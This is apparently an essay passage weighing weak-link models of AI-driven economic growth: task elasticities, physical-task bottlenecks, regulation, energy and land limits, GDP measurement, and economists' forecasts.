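Many of the remaining human tasks are physical. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a personal blog reply to Jones, predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever physical tasks the economy needs. It also predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

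They disagree mostly about speed. As in the simpler task model, growth per person is roughly the automation rate divided by (1 − elasticity), but Jones and Tonetti add a term for people's own improvement. The formula holds while capital's share of income stays constant and people can build machines fast enough.

At the past rate of 1.7 percent a year, machines would automate half of the remaining human tasks in about 41 years. If robots did this in seven years, the rate would be about 10 percent a year, and growth would be nearly 15 percent with an elasticity of 0.3 or 13 percent with an elasticity of 0.2. Over this range, the pace of automation matters much more than the elasticity.

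Bayesian Investor rightly notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show a break caused by recent AI. But the evidence for such a break mostly concerns cognitive work, such as the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, and extending it to wiring and nursing is a guess. Driverless vehicles completed a desert race organized by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in 2005, and Jones uses the two decades since as an example of how slowly such technology can spread. This is only one example, and those early vehicles lacked the general learning abilities of current AI.

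Machines often struggle with physical skills that people find easy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers how this affects automation in two cases. If computing power is limited, people can keep physical work because automating it costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, they keep it only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any cost. A very high cost can therefore delay full automation for a long time without preventing it.

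### How elastic is substitution in the long run?

The next table shows the effect of the elasticity when half of all costs become free.

| Elasticity between tasks | Output if freed inputs stay idle | Output if freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| Two thirds | 4 times | 8 times |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that several models of AI-driven growth set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and a newer draft uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor. The higher values draw on estimates of substitution between capital and labour, which are probably too high for a fixed list of tasks.

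Over several decades, however, people can change how they make things so that a bottleneck matters less. Video calls, for example, replaced some business trips without making aeroplanes faster. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves all tasks, whereas firms would direct research at the bottlenecks. They would have a strong incentive to do so, because if the bottleneck tasks rose from half of costs to nearly all of them, a 1 percent improvement in those tasks would raise output by almost 1 percent rather than half a percent.

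The same critique proposes adding digital workers to the model. This would change less than it seems, because machines in the model already do every automated task. Digital workers would make growth explode only if they could also do the tasks still left to humans, and the full-automation case already covers that.

### Permits, power and land

If machines could do all human tasks, the weak links would be things such as permits, electricity and land. The elasticity between human and machine tasks would matter little, since people could increase every kind of work together. Growth would depend more on how easily the economy could make do without more of whatever remained scarce.

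Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but probably only with lasting worldwide coordination, which falling AI costs would make harder. Their argument is convincing for a ban on AI, but ordinary rules can slow growth without such coordination, because most countries already have medical licences, building permits and safety tests. Hanson listed official permits among his bottlenecks in 1998. Countries that relaxed these rules would grow faster and put pressure on others to follow, so regulation seems more likely to delay explosive growth than to stop it everywhere.

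Building times have a similar effect. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investment and new AI workers reduce growth only slightly in their model. But an essential input can be slower to expand than the average. If output needed electricity in fixed proportion and power companies could expand supply by only 10 percent a year, output could grow no faster than that unless people used electricity more efficiently.

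The weak-link formula gives a rough limit on how much output could grow with fixed land and other natural resources. Suppose these resources account for 5 percent of income, their quantity and productivity are fixed, and everything else becomes unlimited. With an elasticity of one half, output could rise at most 20-fold, which would take about 11 years at 30 percent annual growth. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limit would be about 3.6-fold, which would take about five years at the same rate. Growth would slow before output reached either limit. Fixed resources could therefore rule out infinite output but still allow several years of explosive growth.

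### Would GDP register the change?

The effect of AI services on GDP growth depends on their share of spending, as with Nordhaus's information industry. The quantity of AI services could double every year and still add very little to growth if they became cheap enough.

The weight of legal advice falls because a thousandth legal opinion is worth little to someone who cannot find a flat, so this is not necessarily a measurement error. But GDP can miss real gains when services are free or improve quickly. It is also a poor measure of health. According to Conversable Economist, Jones suggests that AI might give people decades of extra healthy life, which could matter more to them than faster growth.

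In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000 percent a year. These figures imply that the price of AI of a given quality fell by almost 90 percent a year. Other firms use much of this output to make their own products, so GDP reflects that part only through what those firms produce.

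In February, Fortune (2026) reported the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025, almost twice the average rate of the previous decade. He took this as a sign that AI was starting to raise productivity, but official figures later put growth at 2.1 percent. In a paper published in August by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026), Chad Syverson concludes that it is still too early to be sure of any economy-wide effect.

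### What economists forecast

Most economists' forecasts for the next decade are much lower than the figures for explosive growth. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, or at most about 1 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the data he chose and put the gain at 0.7 points a year, or about 7 percent over the decade. Jones and Tonetti cite both estimates.

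Forecasts this low depend partly on how many tasks firms can profitably automate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that most evidence of cost savings comes from tasks relatively easy for AI, so savings on harder tasks may be smaller. But as AI improves, it will also be able to do tasks these estimates leave out. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, even if the change takes thirty years instead of five.
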